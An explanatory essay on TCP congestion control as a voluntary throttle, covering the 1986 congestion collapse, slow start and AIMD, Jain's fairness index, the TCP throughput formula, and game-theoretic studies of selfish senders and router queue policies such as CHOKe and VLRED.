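# TCP congestion control as a voluntary throttle, and what it implies for AI agents

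## How TCP senders limit their own rate

Congestion control is the set of rules computers use to adjust how fast they send data, so that they don't overload the network links between them. On the Internet, it has mainly been handled by the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the software that moves files, email and web pages reliably between machines. A TCP sender slows down when it detects signs of congestion and speeds up again when the signs stop. For most of the Internet's history, nothing outside the sender has forced it to slow down. A limit like this, which works only if the sender applies it to itself, is a voluntary throttle.

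The Internet carries data in packets, which travel separately and are at most about 1,500 bytes on most links. The computers at the two ends of a connection are its endpoints, and the packets of one connection make up a flow. Routers (called gateways in older papers) pass packets from link to link between the endpoints. When packets reach a router faster than the outgoing link can carry them, they wait in a queue, and that link is the bottleneck. The simplest router sends packets in the order they arrived and discards new arrivals when the queue is full. This is called a drop-tail queue.

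Such a router does not notify the sender when it discards a packet, so the sender has to infer the loss from acknowledgements (ACKs), short messages in which the receiver confirms what has arrived. The time from sending a packet to getting its ACK is the round-trip time (RTT). If no ACK arrives before a timer runs out, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again.

A TCP sender limits its unacknowledged data in transit to the smaller of two numbers. The receiver announces one to keep its memory from filling up, and the sender calculates the other, called the congestion window, to avoid overloading the network. The sender transmits about one full window per round trip, so the window determines its rate. For example, a sender with a window of 10 packets and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds sends about 100 packets a second. The first version of TCP had only the receiver's limit.

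### The collapse of October 1986

*Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984), a memo written at Ford Aerospace, gave an early description of how a network could jam without the second limit. A large transfer starts and fills a queue, so every packet takes longer to get through. Once the delay exceeds the longest time that some computer will wait before resending, that computer sends second copies of packets that are still in the queue. The copies lengthen the queue, which causes more computers to resend. Eventually the buffers are full, routers drop packets, and senders transmit everything several times before one copy arrives. Nagle called this congestion collapse. The memo reports that Ford engineers deliberately pushed their own network into this state and found that it did not clear up by itself, with throughput staying at a small fraction of normal. The ARPANET, the research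 network from which the Internet grew, had so far avoided collapse because it had plenty of spare capacity.

In October 1986 the Internet had the first of a series of congestion collapses. Throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart and were connected by three hops through ARPANET switches, fell from 32 kbit/s to 40 bit/s. That drop increases the time needed to send a typed page of 2,000 characters from half a second to nearly seven minutes.

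Van Jacobson at the laboratory and Mike Karels at the university looked for the cause in the TCP software of Berkeley Unix, which many machines on the network ran. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced the trouble to violations of a single principle, the conservation of packets, under which a connection running steadily should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. ACKs make this principle easy to follow. The bottleneck spaces packets out to the rate it can carry, and the ACKs come back with the same spacing, so a sender that releases one packet per ACK sends at the bottleneck's rate without measuring it.

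The first violation came from the retransmission timers. Round-trip times (RTTs) vary widely on a loaded network, and Jacobson calculated that they can be expected to vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity. Under the standard at the time, senders waited about twice the average RTT before resending a packet, which works only for loads up to about 30%. Above that, senders began to resend packets that were only late, when the network had the least room for duplicates. The new software set the timer from both the average RTT and its variation. It also made the sender wait exponentially longer with each further resend of the same packet.

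This part of the repair required no sacrifice from anyone, because a sender that stops resending packets that would have arrived anyway wastes less of its own share of the link. In one of Jacobson's published traces, the old senders together put 25% more onto a link than it could carry. If they had resent only the packets the router discarded, they would still have filled the link with useful data, and the behaviour would have been "anti-social but not self-destructive". Instead, about a quarter of the link went to unnecessary duplicates.

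### A second way to collapse

Better timers mostly cured the collapse that Nagle described, but another kind can occur even when no sender transmits a needless copy. Floyd (2000) distinguishes the two in *Congestion Control Principles*, number 2914 in the RFC series, where the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the Internet's technical standards. She calls the first "classical congestion collapse" and the second "congestion collapse from undelivered packets". In the second, packets use up capacity on one crowded link before a router further along the path discards them.

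Floyd illustrates this with a simulation in which three TCP flows share a 1.5 Mbit/s link with one flow that uses UDP, a simpler protocol with no congestion control of its own. After the shared link, the UDP flow must cross a 128 kbit/s link to reach its receiver, which has only about 9% of the shared link's capacity.

| UDP sends | UDP delivered | TCP delivered | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
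| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 26.3 | 8.4 | 64.5 | 72.8 |
| 58.4 | 8.4 | 32.8 | 41.2 |
| 87.6 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Sending faster gains the UDP sender nothing. Its receiver gets 8.4% whatever the sender does, and everything above that displaces TCP traffic before being dropped at the narrow line. In the last row of the table, the shared link is full, but nine tenths of the traffic it carries is useless.

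The scenario needs at least two congested links on a path, with heavy loss at the second, so it is less general than the first kind. But an endpoint usually can't tell whether its path has one congested link or several. Floyd concludes that, unless the network guarantees delivery of every packet it accepts, the reliable remedy is for the endpoint to cut its rate whenever its packets are lost.

### Slow start and AIMD

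The rule that does the cutting has two parts, one for finding a reasonable rate and one for staying near it.

Slow start is the opening phase of a TCP connection. The congestion window begins at one packet (several on modern systems) and grows by one with each ACK for new data. The first ACK allows two packets, their two ACKs allow four, and the window keeps doubling every round trip. The name is a little misleading, since a window of one packet grows to 64 in only six round trips. Slow start prevents a machine on a fast local network from sending its whole window into a slow long-distance link in one burst. With doubling, the sender never exceeds the path's capacity by more than a factor of two.

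Jacobson compared the same pair of workstations with and without slow start, on a path that offered 20 kilobytes a second. Without slow start, the connection sent almost all its data at least twice, and some of it five times, and used 35% of the available capacity. With slow start it resent nothing. Starting gradually delayed the connection by about two seconds, after which it ran at the full rate.

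The second part is congestion avoidance, which almost everyone now calls AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease). The sender increases its window by one packet per round trip until it detects a sign of congestion, then halves it. In the 1988 code, that sign was a lost packet. Jacobson estimated that on most paths less than 1% of packets were damaged in transit, so a loss almost always meant a full queue. Another advantage of this signal was that every existing router already delivered it.

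TCP senders cut their rate faster than they raise it. On a congested link, traffic left over from one moment adds to the load of the next, so queues grow exponentially, and senders must slow down at least as fast as the queues grow. They must speed up carefully because a network is easy to saturate and slow to recover. Jacobson acknowledges that much of the rest was judgement. He states the additive increase "without justification" and calls his argument for cutting by exactly half handwaving. That argument is that the most likely cause of a loss on a lightly used network is that a second connection has just started, in which case half is the right share. He thought the increase of one packet was almost certainly too large.

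Suppose a connection loses a packet when its window is 32. The sender records half of that, 16, as a threshold, drops the window to 1 and goes through slow start again. At 16 it stops doubling the window and switches to congestion avoidance, adding 1 per round trip. After sixteen more round trips it is back at 32, where it may well lose another packet. In later versions of TCP, if three duplicate ACKs show that one packet is missing while later ones still arrive, the sender resends that packet at once (fast retransmit) and continues from half the window instead of going back to 1 (fast recovery). Plotted over time, the window of a long transfer forms a sawtooth pattern. *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) sets out the full standard, which covers slow start, congestion avoidance, fast retransmit and fast recovery.

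Jacobson tested congestion avoidance by having four pairs of machines at the two Berkeley sites each transfer a megabyte over a shared 230 kbit/s link, with windows large enough to overflow the router's queue. Under the old rules, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions. One connection got 8 kilobytes a second, two got 5, and one got half a kilobyte, while 6 kilobytes a second of the link's 25 kilobytes a second capacity was lost. Under the new rules, the transfers took 8,281 packets, including 89 retransmissions. Two connections got 8 kilobytes a second and two got 4.5, because the receivers in the slower pairs ran older software that sent ACKs in batches.

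### Why the shares even out

None of the four senders knew how many others there were or how much they were getting, yet AIMD led them to roughly comparable shares. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) explains why. Chiu and Jain were engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, and Jacobson says he copied the policy from their group's scheme after hearing Jain present it.

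Suppose two flows with windows of 10 and 70 packets share a bottleneck that can hold 100 packets per round trip. Each flow adds 1 packet to its window per round trip, and both halve their windows when the total reaches 100. After ten round trips the windows are 20 and 80, and halving them to 10 and 40 cuts the gap from 60 to 30. They then grow for 25 round trips, to 35 and 65, and halve to 17.5 and 32.5, a gap of 15. The next cycle reduces the gap to 7.5. Each halving cuts the gap in half, and the equal increases between halvings leave it unchanged.

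To measure how equal a division is, Chiu and Jain use what people now call Jain's fairness index. For n users with allocations x₁ to xₙ it is

F = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

The fairness index equals 1 when all users have the same share and 1/n when one user has everything. If k of the n users split the resource equally and the others get nothing, it equals k/n. It does not depend on the unit of measurement. Its values for the two flows above are as follows.

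| Moment | Flow A | Flow B | Gap | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 70 | 60 | 0.64 |
| Total reaches 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Both halve | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.74 |
| Total reaches 100 | 35 | 65 | 30 | 0.92 |
| Both halve | 17.5 | 32.5 | 15 | 0.92 |
| Total reaches 100 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 15 | 0.98 |
| Both halve | 21.25 | 28.75 | 7.5 | 0.98 |

The fairness index changes only when senders increase their rates. Adding the same amount to a small share and a large one brings their ratio closer to one. Halving both leaves the ratio unchanged but makes room for another increase.

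Other combinations of increase and decrease leave the flows unequal. If both flows subtract a fixed amount on congestion, say 10, instead of halving, they drop from 20 and 80 to 10 and 70, climb back to 20 and 80, and repeat the cycle with a constant gap of 60. If both steps are multiplicative, flows at 10 and 70 grow in proportion to their size to 12.5 and 87.5, then halve to 6.25 and 43.75, and the second flow always keeps seven times the first one's share. Multiplicative increase with a fixed subtraction is worse still, because the smaller flow shrinks toward zero. Subtracting 10 from each flow at 12.5 and 87.5, for example, leaves 2.5 and 77.5.

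Chiu and Jain prove the general case for linear rules, where a user's next load is a + b × the present load, with one pair of constants for increases and another for decreases. If users know only whether the link is over or under its target, the decrease must be purely multiplicative and the increase must include an additive part. A purely additive increase reaches fairness fastest.

The proof makes the strong assumption that all users get the same signal at the same moment and respond together before the next one arrives. Chiu and Jain note that convergence is no longer guaranteed when signals reach users with very different delays. The proof also assumes that every user applies the same rule, and a flow that did not halve its rate when signaled would get a larger share. It therefore shows that following the rule produces equal shares, but not why anyone should follow it.

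### What a flow gets: the throughput formula

AIMD also fixes, fairly precisely, how much capacity a well-behaved flow can obtain. The short derivation in Mathis, Semke and colleagues, in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, starts from the saw-edge. Let the window be W packets when a loss occurs. The sender halves it to W/2 and regains W at one packet per round trip, so a cycle lasts W/2 round trips. The average window over the cycle is three quarters of W, which makes 3W²/8 packets in all. If the path loses a fraction p of packets, evenly spaced, one loss comes every 1/p packets. Setting the two equal gives W = √(8/(3p)), and dividing the data in a cycle by the time it takes gives

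rate ≈ 1.22 × segment size / (RTT × √p),

where the segment size is the data in one packet and 1.22 is the square root of 3/2.

With segments of 1,460 bytes, an RTT of 100 milliseconds and a loss of 1%, the window swings between about 8 and 16 packets and the rate is about 1.4 Mbit/s. Many receivers acknowledge only every second packet, which slows the window's growth and lowers the constant to 0.87, for a rate of about 1 Mbit/s. Because of the square root, a sender's rate doubles only if loss falls to a quarter. Very fast transfers over long paths therefore require very little loss. At 100 milliseconds, 1 Gbit/s would require no more than one loss in about 50 million packets. This is one reason CUBIC, a newer loss-based algorithm, lets the window grow along a curve that does not depend on the RTT. RFC 9438, which defines CUBIC, updates the standard of Allman and colleagues.

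Mathis and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with loss rates from 0.003% to 30%. It matched the results well when loss was below about 1%. At higher loss rates, the sender often lost several packets from one window and had to wait for its retransmission timer to expire. The formula leaves out this delay, which had a large effect by 10% loss. The formula also doesn't fit short connections, which finish before the sawtooth settles. For most practical purposes, it is an upper bound on the rate a standard flow will reach.

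The bound is also used to judge other protocols. A flow is TCP-friendly (Floyd's term is "TCP-compatible") if it uses no more bandwidth than standard TCP would at the same loss rate and RTT, regardless of how it sets its rate. Floyd explicitly says that AIMD with TCP's constants is only one of several acceptable methods.

Because the RTT is in the denominator, two senders can follow the same rule exactly and still get unequal shares. If two flows meet the same loss at the same bottleneck, one with an RTT of 20 milliseconds and the other with 200, they get capacity in the ratio of ten to one, because the first adds its packet per round trip ten times as often. Jain's index for that pair is 0.60, slightly worse than for the 10 and 70 of the earlier example, and here it does not improve with time. TCP fairness is thus a convention about how to behave under loss, and it gives equal shares only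 when the paths have similar RTTs.

### Other rules that might have worked

For more than a decade, most engineers accepted that AIMD was superior. In *Exploring Congestion Control*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) asked whether this was still true now that TCP was much better at recovering from losses. In Reno, an older version of TCP, more than a few losses in one window sent the connection back to slow start, so it was better to increase the sending rate cautiously. With selective acknowledgements (SACK), the receiver reports exactly which packets arrived, and the sender can resend several missing packets without stopping.

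The simulations compared four rules, one for each pairing of additive or multiplicative increase (AI, MI) with additive or multiplicative decrease (AD, MD), while the capacity available to the flows changed over time. They measured goodput, the fraction of available capacity that carried new data. With SACK and drop-tail queues, each rule suited some pattern of capacity changes.

| How available capacity varied | AIMD | AIAD | MIMD | MIAD |
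|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Square wave with brief dips | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Faster square wave, higher peaks | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Slow square wave | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

In the second row, AIMD leaves almost half of the capacity unused because each brief dip makes it lose nearly everything it gained during the preceding peak. But in another pattern, MIMD's multiplicative increase overshot badly, and it reached only 0.21, compared with 0.96 for AIMD.

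Hand-picked patterns are weak evidence of which rule is best, so Akella and colleagues then ran ten flows at a time through thirteen kinds of variation and recorded each rule's largest shortfall from the best of the four. With Reno and drop-tail queues, the shortfalls were 0.06 for AIMD, 0.01 for AIAD and more than 0.5 for both rules with multiplicative increase. With SACK, they were 0.12 for AIMD and AIAD, 0.03 for MIMD and 0.16 for MIAD. When routers also marked packets to signal congestion instead of dropping them, AIMD had the largest shortfall, at 0.18. AIMD was again the best rule when routers gave each flow its own queue.

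AIMD did well on other measures. It had the lowest or nearly the lowest loss in every setting, and under drop-tail queues with SACK it was the only one of the four to share capacity reasonably evenly. Akella and colleagues found that adding a small multiplicative component to AIAD's decrease made it about as fair as AIMD without reducing goodput. They point out that Chiu and Jain's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for fairness.

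Two features of the study limit its conclusions. The AIMD it tested cut the window to 0.8 of its size, where standard TCP at the time cut it to 0.5. And in each run all the test flows used the same rule, because compatibility with existing TCP was deliberately set aside. The results therefore bear on what a designer might choose for all senders at once, not on what happens when one sender among AIMD flows switches to a more aggressive rule. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that the Internet works because AIMD is uniquely right. Several rules would work tolerably well, and much of AIMD's value comes from everyone else running something compatible with it.

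### In what sense compliance is voluntary

The Internet's designers left congestion control to the endpoints because the Internet was supposed to join many kinds of network, and they could not assume that all of them had an admission procedure. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* contrasts this design with networks such as ATM, in which an endpoint had to request resources before it could send anything.

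The sending computer's operating system calculates the congestion window and keeps it in memory. No packet carries the number, so neither the receiver nor any router on the path can read it. A plain drop-tail router also keeps no record of how much each flow has sent, so it has no way to detect that a flow is exceeding its fair share. When its queue is full, it drops the next packet to arrive, regardless of the sender. Jacobson wrote that endpoints can keep total traffic within capacity but cannot ensure that the capacity is divided fairly, because only the routers, where flows meet, have enough information to do that.

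According to Jacobson's own group, the LBL Network Research Group, RFC 1122, the standard for Internet hosts, says that TCP "MUST" implement slow start and congestion avoidance. This "MUST" has less force than most requirements in a protocol standard, because a TCP with no congestion control can still exchange data with any other machine, whereas a program that garbles the format of its packets cannot communicate. RFC 2914, a Best Current Practice, argues mostly from consequences. In it, Floyd warns that if vendors competed to sell a "faster TCP", they would release increasingly aggressive versions until the Internet was chronically congested. Applications could cause the same escalation without changing TCP, by opening several connections where one would do.

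In practice, very few people decide whether to comply. Jacobson and Karels put their algorithms into Berkeley Unix, so anyone who installed the system got the throttle with it. Users would have had to rewrite part of the operating system to remove it. "Voluntary" is therefore a slightly odd word for what the average user does, though it is accurate for the few people who write the networking code.

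Senders also have a selfish reason to limit their rate. Floyd's third reason for congestion control, after preventing collapse and ensuring fairness, is that a flow can reduce its own delay and loss by sending less. This holds where only a few flows share a link, or where routers schedule flows separately. On a link with a great many flows, the loss each flow meets is largely independent of its own behavior, so the private incentive is weakest on the links where the most people depend on restraint.

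Floyd judged the risk from individual cheats to be limited because the Internet aggregates so many flows. She saw the danger in widespread deployment of software that ignores congestion. But from early on, engineers wanted a stronger safeguard than voluntary restraint. Nagle suggested in 1984 that gateways might disconnect computers that failed to respond to a request to slow down. Jacobson expected that a router that dropped packets early to signal congestion would, as a by-product, discard most of a misbehaving host's traffic. He called the router's side of the problem the next big step. Twelve years after Jacobson's paper, Floyd still listed mechanisms for dealing with unresponsive flows as needing research, measurement and deployment.

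## What happens when every sender is selfish

### One defector among compliant flows

Chiu and Jain's proof covers users who all apply the same rule. Suppose instead that each flow has its own rule. Flow i adds aᵢ packets to its window per round trip and, on congestion, cuts the window by a fraction bᵢ. Standard TCP has a = 1 and b = 1/2. *Evolutionary game of N competing AIMD connections* (2017) uses such a model, in which all flows cut their windows at the same moment, whenever they overload the link.

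Once the pattern has settled, each flow regains between two overloads exactly what it gave up at the last one. If its peak window is Wᵢ and overloads come every T round trips, then

bᵢ × Wᵢ = aᵢ × T, so Wᵢ = T × aᵢ / bᵢ.

If all flows on the link have equal RTTs, T is the same for each, so each flow's peak window is proportional to its a/b. A sender that keeps the standard increase but cuts its window by only one eighth peaks at 8T, four times the standard 2T. Because its window also dips less after each cut, its average is 15/16 of its peak, compared with 3/4 for a standard flow. The averages are therefore 7.5T and 1.5T, a ratio of five. Here, defecting means weakening the throttle in this way for one's own gain.

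Here is the effect on ten flows that share a link with room for 100 packets per round trip.

| Defectors | Round trips between overloads | Average window, standard flow | Average window, defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.5 | – | 75 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 28.8 | 81 |
| 10 | 1.25 | – | 9.4 | 94 |

The lone defector nearly quadruples its average, and each of the others loses about a quarter of its own. When all ten defect (the last row), every one of them does better than when all complied, but overloads come four times as often. If each flow loses one packet per overload, the loss rate rises from 2.7% to 8.5%. Whether universal defection hurts anyone therefore depends on how much a lost packet harms the sender, and most of the disagreement between the models below is about that harm.

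The factor of five is also somewhat high, because losses on a busy link hit flows more or less at random, and a flow with more packets in transit gets hit more often. If we repeat the derivation of Mathis and colleagues with a cut of one eighth, a defector gets √5, or about 2.2, times the standard rate at the same loss and RTT, which is still a large gain from changing one constant.

### The TCP Game

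In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues used a game to model what happens when every sender is selfish. The players are TCP senders sharing a bottleneck, and each can choose its own α, the additive increase, and β, the fraction of the window it keeps after a loss. The payoff is goodput, which here means the data a sender transfers in a given time minus the data it had to retransmit.

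Akella and colleagues used analysis and simulation to look for Nash equilibria, sets of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A shared setting of α and β is an equilibrium if no single flow can do better by switching to another setting while all the others keep it. They then examined how efficiently the network ran at these equilibria.

The answer depended on how senders recovered from loss and how routers managed their queues. With Reno-style recovery and drop-tail queues, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. With SACK, they were very inefficient under both drop-tail and Random Early Detection (RED). RED is a form of active queue management (AQM), in which a router drops or marks packets before its queue is full. Under RED, the router discards arriving packets at random, with a probability that rises with the average queue length. Akella and colleagues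 concluded that the Internet of the past could have survived greedy users, but the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them.

Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, restate the SACK result as a formula. If A is the sum of everyone else's increase steps and c the capacity of the link, player i's goodput is

c × αᵢ / (A + αᵢ).

Each sender gets capacity in proportion to its step, as in the derivation above when all flows cut by the same fraction. With nine standard flows on the link, a tenth flow with a step of 2 gets 18% of the capacity. A step of 10 gets it 53%, and a step of 100 gets it 92%. A larger step always gets a sender more capacity, so if β is fixed, selfish senders switch off congestion control by raising α without limit. If α is fixed instead, they switch it off by raising β to 1, which means that nobody cuts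 at all.

### How gentler recovery removed a deterrent

Reno limits greed where SACK does not because Reno recovers poorly from losing several packets in the same window, a known weakness that Fall and Floyd discuss in *Simulation-based Comparisons of Tahoe, Reno, and SACK TCP*. A sender that adds α packets per round trip overshoots a full queue by up to α packets, and a drop-tail router discards the excess more or less together. With a step of 1, the sender usually loses one packet, but with a step of 5 it may lose several from the same window. Reno may then have to wait for its retransmission timer. With a window of 30, an RTT of 100 milliseconds and a timer of one second, the sender could have sent about 300 packets during that wait, and afterwards its window starts again from 1.

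Under Reno, a sender that used a somewhat larger step gained somewhat more capacity, until the bursts of loss began to trigger timeouts. Beyond that point, a larger step lowered the sender's own goodput. This deterrent was an unintended effect of a defect in the recovery code, which engineers fixed because it hurt honest users on lossy paths.

With SACK, the sender can resend five lost packets about as easily as one, and it halves its window only once for the whole burst. The penalty for overshooting by 5 is then nearly the same as for overshooting by 1, but the reward is five times as large. RED probably also weakens the deterrent, because random early drops are less likely than a full drop-tail queue to take several packets in a row from one flow.

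Better loss recovery helped every user and the network as long as people followed the rule, but it also removed much of the reason to follow it, which makes a voluntary throttle harder to sustain.

Going back to fragile recovery was hardly an option, so Akella and colleagues proposed that routers impose the penalty instead. Fair queueing, in which a router gives each flow its own queue and serves the queues in turn, could do this, but it requires the router to keep track of flows. They found that a much simpler mechanism, based on an existing rule called CHOKe, was enough to make the equilibria efficient again. Under CHOKe, when a packet arrives at a congested router, the router picks a packet at random from those already waiting and compares the two. If both belong to the same flow, it drops both. Otherwise it treats the arrival as RED would. A flow that fills half the queue has a 50% chance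 of a match for each new packet, compared with 1% for a flow that fills 1% of the queue. The router therefore penalizes the flows that take the most room, without keeping records of what each flow has sent.

### Queues that treat every packet alike

Comparing two packets matters a good deal. In *Oblivious AQM and Nash Equilibria*, Dutta, Goel and Heidemann examined what a router can achieve without it. They call a queue rule oblivious if it ignores which flow a packet belongs to, as drop-tail and RED both do.

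Dutta and colleagues model players who are less constrained than those of the TCP Game. Each player chooses an average sending rate, without windows or AIMD, and its packets arrive at random times (a Poisson process, which they admit is a poor model of Internet traffic). The payoff is again goodput, the sending rate times the fraction of packets that get through. Under these assumptions, they prove that neither drop-tail nor RED has a Nash equilibrium, because at any combination of rates a user can gain by sending faster.

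Suppose ten users share an overloaded link and each sends at 20% of its capacity. The total is 200%, so the router drops half the traffic and each user gets 10%. If one user doubles its rate, the total rises to 220% and the drop rate rises from 50% to about 55%. The greedy user now gets 18% and the others get 9% each. It causes all of the extra loss but bears only a small part of it. RED doesn't change this, because its drop probability rises too gently and rises for everyone at once.

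Dutta and colleagues say Akella's group showed that RED has no Nash equilibrium, but that group's own abstract describes inefficient equilibria. The two descriptions are probably closer than they look, because if a sender always benefits from a larger step, there is no equilibrium when step size is unlimited, but there is one at the maximum when it is capped.

An oblivious router can have an equilibrium if its drop probability rises steeply enough. Dutta and colleagues built one called Virtual Load RED (VLRED). Ordinary RED bases its drop probability on the measured queue, which its own drops keep short, while VLRED uses the queue that would form in an unlimited buffer if the router dropped nothing. The length of this virtual queue is L = λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the total load as a fraction of the link's capacity, so it grows without limit as the load approaches capacity. The drop probability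 rises linearly from 0 at a minimum value of L to 1 at a maximum value M.

A user has no reason to change its rate when the gain from sending slightly more exactly balances the extra loss on everything it already sends. For n users, that condition works out to

L² + (n + 1) × L − n × M = 0.

Here are the solutions for M = 20 and a minimum of 0.

| Users | Load offered | Packets dropped | Capacity used |
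|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 48% | 47% |
| 100 | 94% | 85% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 98% | 2% |

VLRED stops the escalation, since users never send more than the link can carry. But the router keeps them within that limit by dropping nearly everything they send. As the number of users grows, each one bears a smaller share of the loss it causes, so the threatened loss has to become more extreme to deter anyone.

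A second design, EN-AQM, avoids this and guarantees an efficient equilibrium, which Dutta and colleagues call surprising for an oblivious rule. They also prove that under every oblivious rule, the equilibrium is highly sensitive to growth in the number of users, so selfish senders would have trouble finding it. On a real link, where flows constantly start and finish, the equilibrium would keep shifting. This makes a fairly strong case for letting the router look at flow labels, either with little computation, as in CHOKe, or with full fair queueing, which Scott Shenker had analysed in similar game-theoretic terms.

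### A tragedy of the commons, with and without duplicates

The TCP Game and Dutta's proofs concern the end state, in which everyone is selfish. *A mathematical model for the TCP Tragedy of the Commons* (López, del Rey Almansa and colleagues, 2005) works out the path to that state, one defector at a time. It defines a game as a tragedy of the commons if a compliant host always gains by defecting, however many others already have, and if each host gets less when all have defected than when all complied.

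In their model, N hosts send packets through one router with a drop-tail queue of m packets. Time is divided into slots, and the outgoing link carries one packet per slot. Compliant hosts take turns, each sending once every N slots, which represents a TCP that works perfectly. A greedy host (they call it "evil") ignores the turns and sends in each slot with probability p. It also resends each packet until it reaches its destination, so copies queue up behind the original.

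López and colleagues prove that the game is a tragedy if m is less than N − 2 and p is greater than 2/(N − m). Their formulas give the following rates for 25 hosts, a 20-packet queue and greedy hosts that send in every slot. The rates are scaled so that each host gets 1 when all comply.

| Greedy hosts | Rate of a greedy host | Rate of a compliant host |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
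| 5 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.56 | – |

The first host to defect raises its own rate by only 14% but halves everyone else's. Once five hosts have defected, even they are worse off than when every host complied. None of them would gain by complying again, because compliant hosts are doing far worse. The last compliant host would increase its rate fourteenfold by defecting. In this model, the initial incentive to defect may be small, and compliance is most fragile once some hosts have defected.

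When the queue has room for only 5 packets, the first sender to defect gets 3.6 times its old rate, and if every sender defects, each still gets 0.83 times its old rate. Longer queues hold more useless copies of packets, which increases the collective damage and reduces the individual reward. López and colleagues point out that the incentive to defect is therefore weakest where universal defection does the most harm.

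They checked the model against simulations of actual TCP with 25 senders on 100 kbit/s lines and queues of 2 to 100 packets. The greedy version never reduced its congestion window and resent packets after a fixed 200 milliseconds. On lines that slow, ten queued 500-byte packets take 400 milliseconds to clear, so a greedy sender would often resend packets that were still in the queue. The simulated rates followed the same pattern as the model's.

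But a greedy sender has no reason to resend packets needlessly, since the copies take up room it could use for new data. López and colleagues also analysed a version of the model without duplicates, in which the tragedy shrinks as the greedy hosts become greedier. If all of them send in every slot, each gets exactly the rate it had when everyone took turns. The researchers found this conclusion unnatural because it would mean that the Internet needs no congestion control beyond encouraging users to send as much as possible. They added duplicates to make the model more realistic.

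### A network with no congestion control at all

In *Is the "Law of the Jungle" Sustainable for the Internet?* (2009), Bonald, Feuillet and Proutière assume that every source always sends at its maximum rate, even when its packets are dropped. The sources never send useless duplicates, because they use an ideal erasure code, which turns a file into a stream of packets and lets the receiver rebuild the file from any sufficiently large set of them. It therefore makes no difference which packets the routers drop. Practical codes come close to this ideal. *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control* cites fountain codes as proof that bulk transfers can tolerate loss, and concludes that a sender which can tolerate the losses it causes has little to gain from conforming to congestion control.

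Transfers in the model start at random and end when the receiver has enough packets. Efficiency here means the highest demand the network can sustain without unfinished transfers piling up indefinitely. Congestion collapse generally does not occur, though most engineers would have expected it. Efficiency stays above 90% on most network layouts, as long as each source's maximum rate is one or two orders of magnitude below the capacity of the links.

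Selfish senders waste no capacity on a single link. The link is always full, every packet that gets through is useful, and dropped packets never used the link. Waste comes only from packets that cross one link and are dropped at the next, which is the second kind of collapse in Floyd's account. For example, one source might send across two 100 Mbit/s links in a row, while each link also carries a local source. If all three send at 100 Mbit/s, the long-distance source gets 50 Mbit/s through the first link. At the second, 150 Mbit/s arrive for 100 Mbit/s of capacity, and only 33 of its 50 Mbit/s get through. The other 17 took up space on the first link that the local source could have used. If each source can send only 1 Mbit/s, a link drops packets only when more than a hundred sources are active at once, and even then the excess is usually a small part of the traffic.

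The condition on source rates matters most. It describes a network in which slow access lines feed a fast core, so the lines limit how fast anyone can send, and no sender can remove that limit. The condition fails when a fast server sends to a customer on a slow line, as in Floyd's simulation. But Bonald and colleagues find that efficiency is 100% in all cases if routers follow a simple fair drop policy, which divides each link evenly among the flows.

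This measure of efficiency also omits much of what people notice. Permanently full queues cause long delays, which matter a great deal in a phone call but barely affect the sustainable load. The result also requires all senders to use erasure coding. Ordinary TCP flows that shared a link with such senders would be starved, much like the compliant hosts in the table above. So the model shows that a selfish Internet could work if its engineers had designed it for selfishness, but it is less reassuring about an Internet of TCP senders in which some begin to defect.

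### What the games leave out

Christin and colleagues point out that SACK spread across the Internet and the predicted collapse did not follow. They add that SACK and NewReno (an improved Reno) have similar equilibria and already carried the overwhelming majority of traffic in 2004, so a lucky mixture of TCP versions is unlikely to explain the absence of a collapse.

They suggest that senders follow the rule because defecting takes effort. A Nash equilibrium assumes that players will change strategy for even a tiny gain. In an ε-equilibrium, players change only if they would gain more than ε, which can represent the effort of modifying an operating system. Suppose all n senders on a link use the standard step of 1, and nobody can raise it by more than K. Then following the rule is an ε-equilibrium whenever ε is at least c × K/n. With many senders, the gain is so small that almost any effort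 outweighs it.

The bound is less reassuring than it sounds because it is relative to the capacity of the whole link. If 10,000 flows share a 1 Gbit/s link equally, each gets 100 kbit/s. A sender that raises its step from 1 to 10 gains about 900 kbit/s. That is less than a thousandth of the link's capacity, but it makes the sender's own transfers ten times as fast, which many people would accept some trouble to get.

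The cost argument is better at explaining who could defect. A company that ships an operating system can make the change once for millions of machines. Under the SACK formula, though, it gains proportionally less than a lone defector would. If one flow among 100 raises its step to 10, it gets about nine times its former share. If one vendor's software runs 50 of the flows and raises the step for all of them, their combined share goes from 50% to 91%, or 1.8 times, because the vendor's customers now compete mostly with each other. A vendor that ran every flow would gain nothing. The concentration of software among a few vendors may therefore have protected the throttle, although an 80% increase would still be a selling point.

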